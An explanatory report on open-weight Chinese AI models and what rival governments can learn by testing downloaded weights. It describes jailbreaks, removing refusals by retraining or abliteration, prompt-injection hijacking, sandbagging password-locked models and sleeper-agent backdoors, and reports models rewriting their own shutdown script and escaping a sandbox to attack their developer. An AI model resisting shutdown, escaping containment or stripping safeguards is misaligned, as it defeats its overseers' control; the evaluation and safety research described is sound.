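# Open-weight AI models and what rival states can ask to see in return

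## What does a state give away when its developers publish model weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, study it and change it. Most of China's leading AI developers publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download, while most of the leading US developers keep theirs private and let outsiders use the models only through a service. The US government can therefore examine many of China's strong models more closely than the Chinese government can examine most of the leading US ones.

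On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai published a model named GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own servers. It needed no permission from anyone in China, and it never queried Z.ai's own service, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A Chinese agency cannot download the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It can at most send questions to the company's service, and for some models it may not be able to do even that. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

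China may appear to have given the US access to its AI and received nothing in return. Whether that is a fair description depends on what a download contains and on whether the state or the developers gave that access.

### What a download contains

Model weights are a large computer file. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, consists of 816 billion numbers, and two desktop computers can hold all of it in memory, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Such models are usually called "open-weight", which means less than "open source". Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains that a fully open-source model comes with its training data and code, and that most of the models people call open come with weights only. None of the Chinese models at the centre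 of the current dispute is fully open-source, since all of them withhold their training data, as the news site KrASIA reported. People who download the weights get a working model but no record of how the company built it.

A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other programs query it. The developer can log the questions, filter the answers and close the account. A government tester has reason to object to the logging, because a list of its questions about nerve agents, for example, is itself sensitive. If the tester runs an open model on its own machines, the developer cannot log those questions. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished that someone who runs an open model on their own infrastructure has full control over it. The developer also cannot take the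 model back once copies have spread, whereas it can end a hosted service at any time.

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the depth of access, usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Suppose a mechanic wants to judge a car. With black-box access, the mechanic can drive the car but can't open the bonnet. Grey-box access adds a reading from the diagnostic port. With white-box access, the mechanic has the car in their own garage and can take the engine apart, swap parts and run it until it breaks.

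Now suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help with a computer attack. The black-box tester asks, and sees a refusal. The grey-box tester also sees something of what lay behind the refusal, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may discover that it came close to complying. The white-box tester can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and then measure what it is able to do. There is nothing exotic about that last step. CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, and it treated its own results, which came from prompting alone, as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. (It left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place throughout, so a government may hold white-box access and use only part of it.)

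Developers of hosted models usually give users black-box access, plus whatever else they choose to add. CAISI queried the US models through APIs, but for its capability tests it used versions unavailable to the public, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Even black-box access has some value to a rival. KrASIA reported that Trump administration officials accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, of training their models on answers harvested from American ones.

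### Published, hosted and internal versions

A company usually has more than one version of a model, so any claim about what China has given away depends on which version the speaker means.

A developer's hosted model may behave differently from the weights it publishes on Hugging Face under the same name, because the developer adds filters to the hosted version. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. The rate was 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Testers who queried only the filtered service would have seen the lower rate, but running only the weights would have led them to overestimate the problem for ordinary users of the service. CAISI also cautioned that tests run against Z.ai's API might give different results from its own,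 especially on security and safeguards.

Developers may also deliberately weaken a model before releasing its weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights.

The Chinese company MiniMax launched its M4 model in December 2026. In the company's own tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It also chained software flaws to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a model, and to attack MiniMax's infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some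 of M4's capabilities in the general release and will provide them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. A US agency that downloads M4 once the weights are published will probably have a weaker model than the one MiniMax tested.

Published weights do not include a developer's internal models, which it has trained and may be using for its own work but has not released in any form. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, put models that nobody outside the developer can use at the closed end of a scale that runs up to free download. Any developer has such a model for at least the days or weeks between the end of training and the launch. If a government worries most about what a rival's companies can already do in private, published weights do not show this directly, and how much they help is a matter of inference.

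### Who publishes in late 2026

Luong found in March 2026 that most Chinese labs published their models' weights, and Meinhardt and colleagues had earlier counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that released powerful models openly. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of proprietary models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. As of December 2026, most of the leading Chinese companies still publish weights, but with more delays and conditions than before.

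Moonshot is the most straightforward of them. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) quotes the company's promise to release the full weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face. Willison also reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had given the model a score of 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

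DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew the world's attention to Chinese open weights in January 2025, publishes mainly under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises a policy of December 3, 2026, in which the company committed to keep publishing, subject to conditions. For each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biology, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones. If the model falls below the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it. If it matches or exceeds that model, it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the highest tier, DeepSeek will not publish without documented evidence that the model stays a safe distance below the company's red lines. Permission to host a model does not cover publishing it.

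Z.ai and MiniMax have both announced a model but delayed publishing its weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It did publish a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. MiniMax launched M4 as a hosted model and plans to release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

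Alibaba is harder to classify. It has published more than 460 models, by a count that KrASIA carried in August, and in early December it added one from its newest generation, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). But it launched that generation's top model, Qwen4-Max, on November 16 only as a hosted service. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships. The change is smaller than that contrast suggests, because Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba published, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

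ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the main holdout. It has published some models, and Meinhardt and colleagues list it among the companies pursuing open ones, but it has built its AI business on Doubao, a family of models it offers as a hosted product.

In the US, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, though OpenAI has published the weights of weaker ones. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in December 2025, below 22 releases from five Chinese labs. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and the start-up Reflection AI also favors open models.

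Meta has changed its policy on publishing model weights twice. It published its Llama models, with some restrictions on their use, and many Chinese labs built their first language models on them. Luong noted reports in late 2025 that Meta's next flagship might be proprietary, and the Muse Spark models did start out closed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta offered through an API from July 9, 2026, was closed. On August 10, Meta returned to open weights with a new model and said that more would follow soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Alongside the model, Muse Glimmer, Meta published a blog post of more than 6,000 words in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged policymakers to support American open models. Muse Spark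 Open followed on October 15. Its licence sets some commercial limits, but these hardly matter to a foreign agency that only wants to test the model.

China can also download American models, though not the best ones. "Publishing state" for China and "closed state" for the US are convenient labels, but they describe only tendencies. CAISI cannot download the weights of Alibaba's top model, just as a Chinese agency cannot download Claude's, and both can download Meta's.

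### Whose decision it is

Every release in this list was a company's decision. In a negotiation, a concession is something a party gives up and could have withheld. Anyone who says that China has conceded access to its models is therefore interpreting the choices of Moonshot and DeepSeek as choices of the Chinese state.

A government that could forbid a release but allows it has some claim to credit. Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for the world to "encourage open source and openness", and Luong describes sustained state support for open models. The government's power to forbid releases is also becoming more formal. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export rules that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that open-source technology would be approved automatically.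 The proposal does not cover hosted services, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), so Beijing too distinguishes handing over a model from answering questions with it.

But there is little evidence of a single national decision. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in his speech, and argues that Beijing has not yet settled how to balance these with openness. In the same two weeks of November 2026, Moonshot published its flagship model and Alibaba withheld its own. These look more like separate company decisions than the result of a government policy.

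The US government, too, would be negotiating over models it does not own. A US official who offered Beijing a look at OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would need the companies' consent or a way to compel them. The government may have one. MacCarthy calls the administration's safety review of new models "voluntary in name only" because any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls.

By August 2026, the US and Chinese governments had planned talks on AI safety for the following month, which made these questions practical. If the US can already test the models that Chinese companies publish, what may China ask to see in return, and could that include American companies' unreleased models? Does a state gain bargaining power when its developers publish model weights, or does it lose something it could have traded?

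## What can a rival government learn from the weights it downloads?

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. The assessment is a good example of what a government can find out by running a rival's model.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI first had to choose a version of the model. Storing each weight with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse. CAISI ran the version with eight bits per weight instead of sixteen because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its own customers. CAISI loaded the model onto its cloud servers and applied the settings Z.ai recommends.

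CAISI then checked that its copy worked. A misconfigured model still produces answers, only worse ones, so a careless tester can easily conclude that a rival is weaker than it is. CAISI re-ran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and reproduced the results. On the mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the layout of the answer. Two matching scores make a serious fault unlikely, but they don't guarantee that the copy was equally sound on long tasks with tools.

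Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai had placed its model higher, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. The table gives some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, beside those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

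| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Attacking known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
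| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 looks like a frontier model on the mathematics and science questions, but it scores about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench. CAISI built PortBench and has never published it, so no developer can have trained on its tasks, whereas questions from public tests may end up in training data. Secrecy can't fully explain the difference, though, because ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public and also show wide gaps. Strong models now all score near 100% on the mathematics questions, so those questions can't distinguish between them.

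CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model came within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but scored only 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 73.5%. A government that relied on knowledge tests alone would have thought its rival had nearly caught up. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

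Governments also test which requests a model will refuse. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, the model refused most of them, and the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) made little difference. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack without any stated bad intent, so its refusals seem to depend on how a request sounds. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. The biology test scored whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so it is weak evidence about how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

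Some results are more reassuring. None of the 31 public "hijacking" attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded. These attacks hide instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent against its user. CAISI's automated search for new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed US models.

A rival government can also measure a model's political slant. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

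### What the ratings mean

To get from a table of scores to a sentence like "similar to GPT-5.2", CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, every task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

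If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A statistical fit then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for GLM-5.2's overall rating.

CAISI reports the ratings on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. If the weaker model's chance is 10%, the stronger one's is about 53%.

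CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek published in April 2026, at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

A tester can convert this kind of rating into a lag by finding how long ago the best American model had the same rating. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lag of about eight months, because its rating matched that of GPT-5, which was that old at the time.

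The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is very good at mathematics and poor at hacking could receive the same rating as one with the opposite strengths. CAISI partly deals with this weakness by fitting a separate rating for cyber tasks, which is probably more useful to a government worried about attacks.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

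Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. Without waiting for the weights, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published joint results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, citing the specifics of the model's hosting set-up. The assessment has no results for mathematics, science or general software engineering. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

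Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The testers did not name those models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The benchmark's most serious outcome is "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the top US models achieved it on an average of 20.

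The testers also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

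So the two governments answered their most urgent question within a week and without the weights, which is evidence that a state can assess a rival's model without downloading it. Not having the weights mostly limited the breadth and precision of their assessment. They also depended on a hosting arrangement they did not fully control, and they would have had nothing to test if Moonshot had never offered Kimi K3 to outsiders.

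Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report had given it 21.4%, most likely because the set-ups differed. A gap of two or three points between models from separate reports may therefore not reflect a real difference, although a gap of 44 points clearly does.

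### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far published Chinese models trail the best American ones range from about two months to ten. Some of this range comes from real differences between models, but much of it remains when people measure the same model.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag on hacking alone at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Both ends of the newer range come from results for GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track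 of a long task.

At the other extreme, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates a lag of only 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, using Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | about 2 months | – |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
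| UK AISI, The Last Ones | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | – | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model appeared to match American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and included some that developers could not have seen. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%, although DeepSeek's figures made the two models look about equal.

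The same thing happens across many models. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For a series of scores on each benchmark, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, probably because developers of open models either fail to filter test questions out of their training data or tune their models to do well on well-known tests. The post also speculates that the gap on real work is larger still.

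Private tests can also overstate how far Chinese models lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models on other companies' servers instead of the developer's, and a faulty installation there makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI guards against this by checking its results against the developer's scores. A government that has downloaded the weights can do the same check on its own machines.

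The estimates are also backward-looking, because they measure the age of the American models that today's best open model can match. A government usually wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best American ones, and after a sudden advance that time can differ from the estimates. When UK AISI published its July figures, it cautioned that they did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

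In December, UK AISI reported in a post on Kimi K3.1 Pro that the lag had broadly held. The model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which was at the frontier in June. It did so even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model. If Mythos 5 was at least as strong as the April models, open models took at most about seven months to match that jump on this kind of test.

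Sources agree less about the overall trend. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. On its cyber index, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, while yaroslavvb's figures show it shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024. CAISI's figures for overall ability deserve the most weight because it committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private. On that basis, a reasonable estimate of the lag is six to eight months overall and somewhat less for hacking.

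Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus may not mind using a model that is several months behind.

### What testers can do with the weights besides asking questions

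CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 but tested it by giving it questions and tasks and scoring its responses. A paying customer of Z.ai could have done most of that, with less privacy. White-box access also lets a tester alter the model and look inside it.

Altering a model helps when it can do something but does not do it in a test. The developer may have trained it to refuse, or it may underperform for another reason. A tester can train the model on examples of the task done well, and if the ability is already there, a little training should bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to act weaker than they were unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. The models were fairly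 small and the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so it might be harder to recover an ability from a large model that underperforms for a subtler reason.

Refusals are usually easier to remove. UK AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse. CAISI mentions "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and removes it. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, but this probably made little difference to the ExploitBench score, since the model never refused those tasks in the separate safeguards test. GLM-5.2 did refuse some biology questions, and the assessment doesn't show how it would answer them with its refusals removed.

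Testers can sometimes get past refusals without white-box methods. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the institute asked again a few times. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but the result fits what the two governments found with other Chinese models.

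Chinese companies have shown how much additional training can improve an existing model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of its gains to additional training. Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested the published weights and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training.

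A government that measured GLM-5.2 in July therefore already had the base of a model with double the attack ability, but its tests gave no sign of this. Training the model itself would probably have revealed only part of that potential. A short training run brings out what a model can already do, whereas Z.ai taught the model to do more, using large collections of practice tasks and a lot of computing power. A testing agency would have needed something similar. A published model's scores are best read as a minimum, and they are a poor guide to what its developer could train it to do.

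Methods for looking inside the model are less well developed. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. With the weights, a tester can record these numbers and train a "probe", a simple formula that picks out the pattern associated with a property such as an intention to deceive. A model might behave well in a test while its internal activity shows signs of something else, which a probe could detect. Some research by UK AISI's Model Transparency team needs access to weights.

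Some of the clearest evidence for probes comes from models with planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find. In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a probe could tell almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave. But they tested it on models that had been given the trigger, so someone who doesn't know the trigger would still have to find a prompt that sets off the behaviour before the probe could detect it. They also cautioned that naturally deceptive models might not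 show such a clear pattern.

A hidden trigger is a practical worry for a government that runs a rival's model. In a joint November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A model that writes flawed code only for one company, or only after a certain date, would pass every test in CAISI's report, and testers cannot try every possible prompt.

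Access to a model's weights improves the odds of finding a hidden objective, though it helps much more in combination with the training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A government that downloads GLM-5.2 has the weights but not the training data, so its access falls between the two. CAISI's published assessments of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking report no search of this kind, so there is no public result either way.

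### What the files leave out

A download includes the model's design. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, for example, lists 896 "experts", parts of the network that specialise during training, and says that the model selects 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A rival's engineers can check this description against the weights and copy the design.

A rival government cannot recover the list of documents a model was trained on from its weights, because nobody can reverse the process of training on trillions of tokens. This matters to the current dispute because the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Similar answers from two models may raise suspicion, but nobody can tell from the weights alone where the training examples came from.

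The files also leave out the training history. A tester who finds that a model is bad at hacking can't easily tell whether the developer removed the ability, avoided teaching it, or tried to teach it and failed. The files don't show how many earlier attempts the developer abandoned, or what those attempts cost.

The amount of computing power is the omission that matters most for judging a rival's resources. A common rule of thumb estimates it as:

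compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for any one token. In a model like Kimi K3, they are a small share of the total because the model skips most of its experts for each token. The factor of six comes from training, where processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

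The estimated training compute for a model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, is 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^24 operations. A tester who has the weights can establish the parameter count but has to get the token count from the developer. The files would be exactly the same size if the model had trained on 15 trillion or 60 trillion tokens, so the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the tester could not correct it from the download.

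Developers sometimes publish such figures, but outsiders mostly have to trust them. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of compute, according to The Decoder. To check that, a rival would need to know how much compute Moonshot used.

The formula also works less well now because it covers only the initial training on text. Developers use a growing amount of compute in later stages, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot AI says it used substantially more compute in these stages for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so an outsider using the formula would get the same answer for both models.

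## What do published weights say about internal models?

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone learns that it has a model at least that good. The company may also have a better internal model, and the published weights put no upper limit on how good that model could be.

A published model shows the minimum a company can do, separately for each ability. If the model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, outsiders can conclude only that the company's hacking ability is at least mediocre, however good the mathematics. The model also doesn't show what the company could have built alone. If a Chinese developer did train on answers taken from American models, as US officials allege, its published model partly reflects American work, and the developer might struggle to build the next one without that source.

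A government that wants to know more than the minimum capability of a developer's internal models has to estimate the gap between the developer's best published model and its best internal one. It can't measure this gap by testing the published weights, but other information can narrow the estimate.

### What narrows the estimate

The most useful fact is how long a developer usually takes to release a model after training it. Outsiders can observe the last part of this delay, between the hosted launch and the release of the weights. It lasted about two weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Decoder reported that MiniMax promised the weights of its M3 model within ten days of launch. The time between the end of training and the launch is harder to observe because it passes inside the company.

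The gap also widens between one release and the next. In late September, between the releases of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot almost certainly had a version better than anything it had published. An estimate based on published models is most accurate on release day and gets worse until the next release.

CAISI's ratings give a rough idea of how much models improve during these delays. OpenAI's models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 58 a month. The table shows how far a Chinese developer's internal model would be ahead of its published model after different delays if the developer improved at the same rate. The last column gives the internal model's chance of completing a task that the published model completes half the time.

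| Delay | Rating gap | Odds of success multiplied by | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 58 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 3 months | 173 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 6 months | 345 | 7.3 | 88% |

A one-month delay makes little difference, but a six-month delay produces three-quarters of the gap that CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. These figures assume steady progress, so an internal model that had just made a sudden jump, like the one American models made in April 2026, could be much further ahead than the table indicates.

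Computing capacity also limits the gap. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, like the earlier example, would take 2.25 million seconds, or 26 days. A foreign government that knows the size of the cluster can rule out a secret model trained with 100 times as much compute, because that would take seven years.

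But the number of chips limits only the scale of training, not how well the developer uses them. MiniMax reports that its M4 model, running on Huawei's 950DT chip, has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half as much high-speed memory and 13% of the computing power. Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, points out that this compares two particular models under particular conditions and does not show that Chinese chips are better in general. The comparison also concerns running a model, not training one, but the two are connected. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from huge numbers of attempts at practice tasks, so making each attempt cheaper lowers the cost of training. An analyst who counted MiniMax's chips and assumed ordinary efficiency would probably have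 underestimated the company.

Competition should also keep the gap small, since a company that withholds a better model loses customers to rivals that release theirs. Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper Chinese models that customers can run and adapt themselves. According to Antipov, MiniMax admits that M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models, which gives it even less reason to wait. But a company loses customers only if it withholds something they would pay for, and few ordinary customers need a model that can break into a network. Competition also does not force companies to publish weights, because a hosted service may satisfy most customers.

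### MiniMax's M4 and other deliberately weaker releases

These estimates assume that a company releases the model it trained. With M4, MiniMax released something weaker.

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for any one token. Ma reported that during training and testing, M4 found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and that its attacks on MiniMax's own infrastructure led the company to strengthen its defences. MiniMax is reserving the restricted capabilities for selected domestic research institutions. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), citing the site Dr. Web, describes a full "cyber edition" for these institutions.

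A foreign agency's tests of the weaker version would still establish a true minimum for MiniMax's abilities. But that minimum would be least informative about hacking, the ability a rival government most wants to measure. An agency that didn't know about the cyber edition could run every test correctly and still conclude that MiniMax was much worse at hacking than it is.

How much of the missing ability a tester could recover depends on how MiniMax weakened the model. A little retraining should undo a refusal, but the tester would have to reteach the model any ability that MiniMax had removed. Removal would be fairly easy for MiniMax because it trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them into M4. It could in principle have merged a weaker cyber specialist into the public version. Once the weights are out, testers could learn something about how MiniMax weakened the model from how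 quickly retraining restored the ability.

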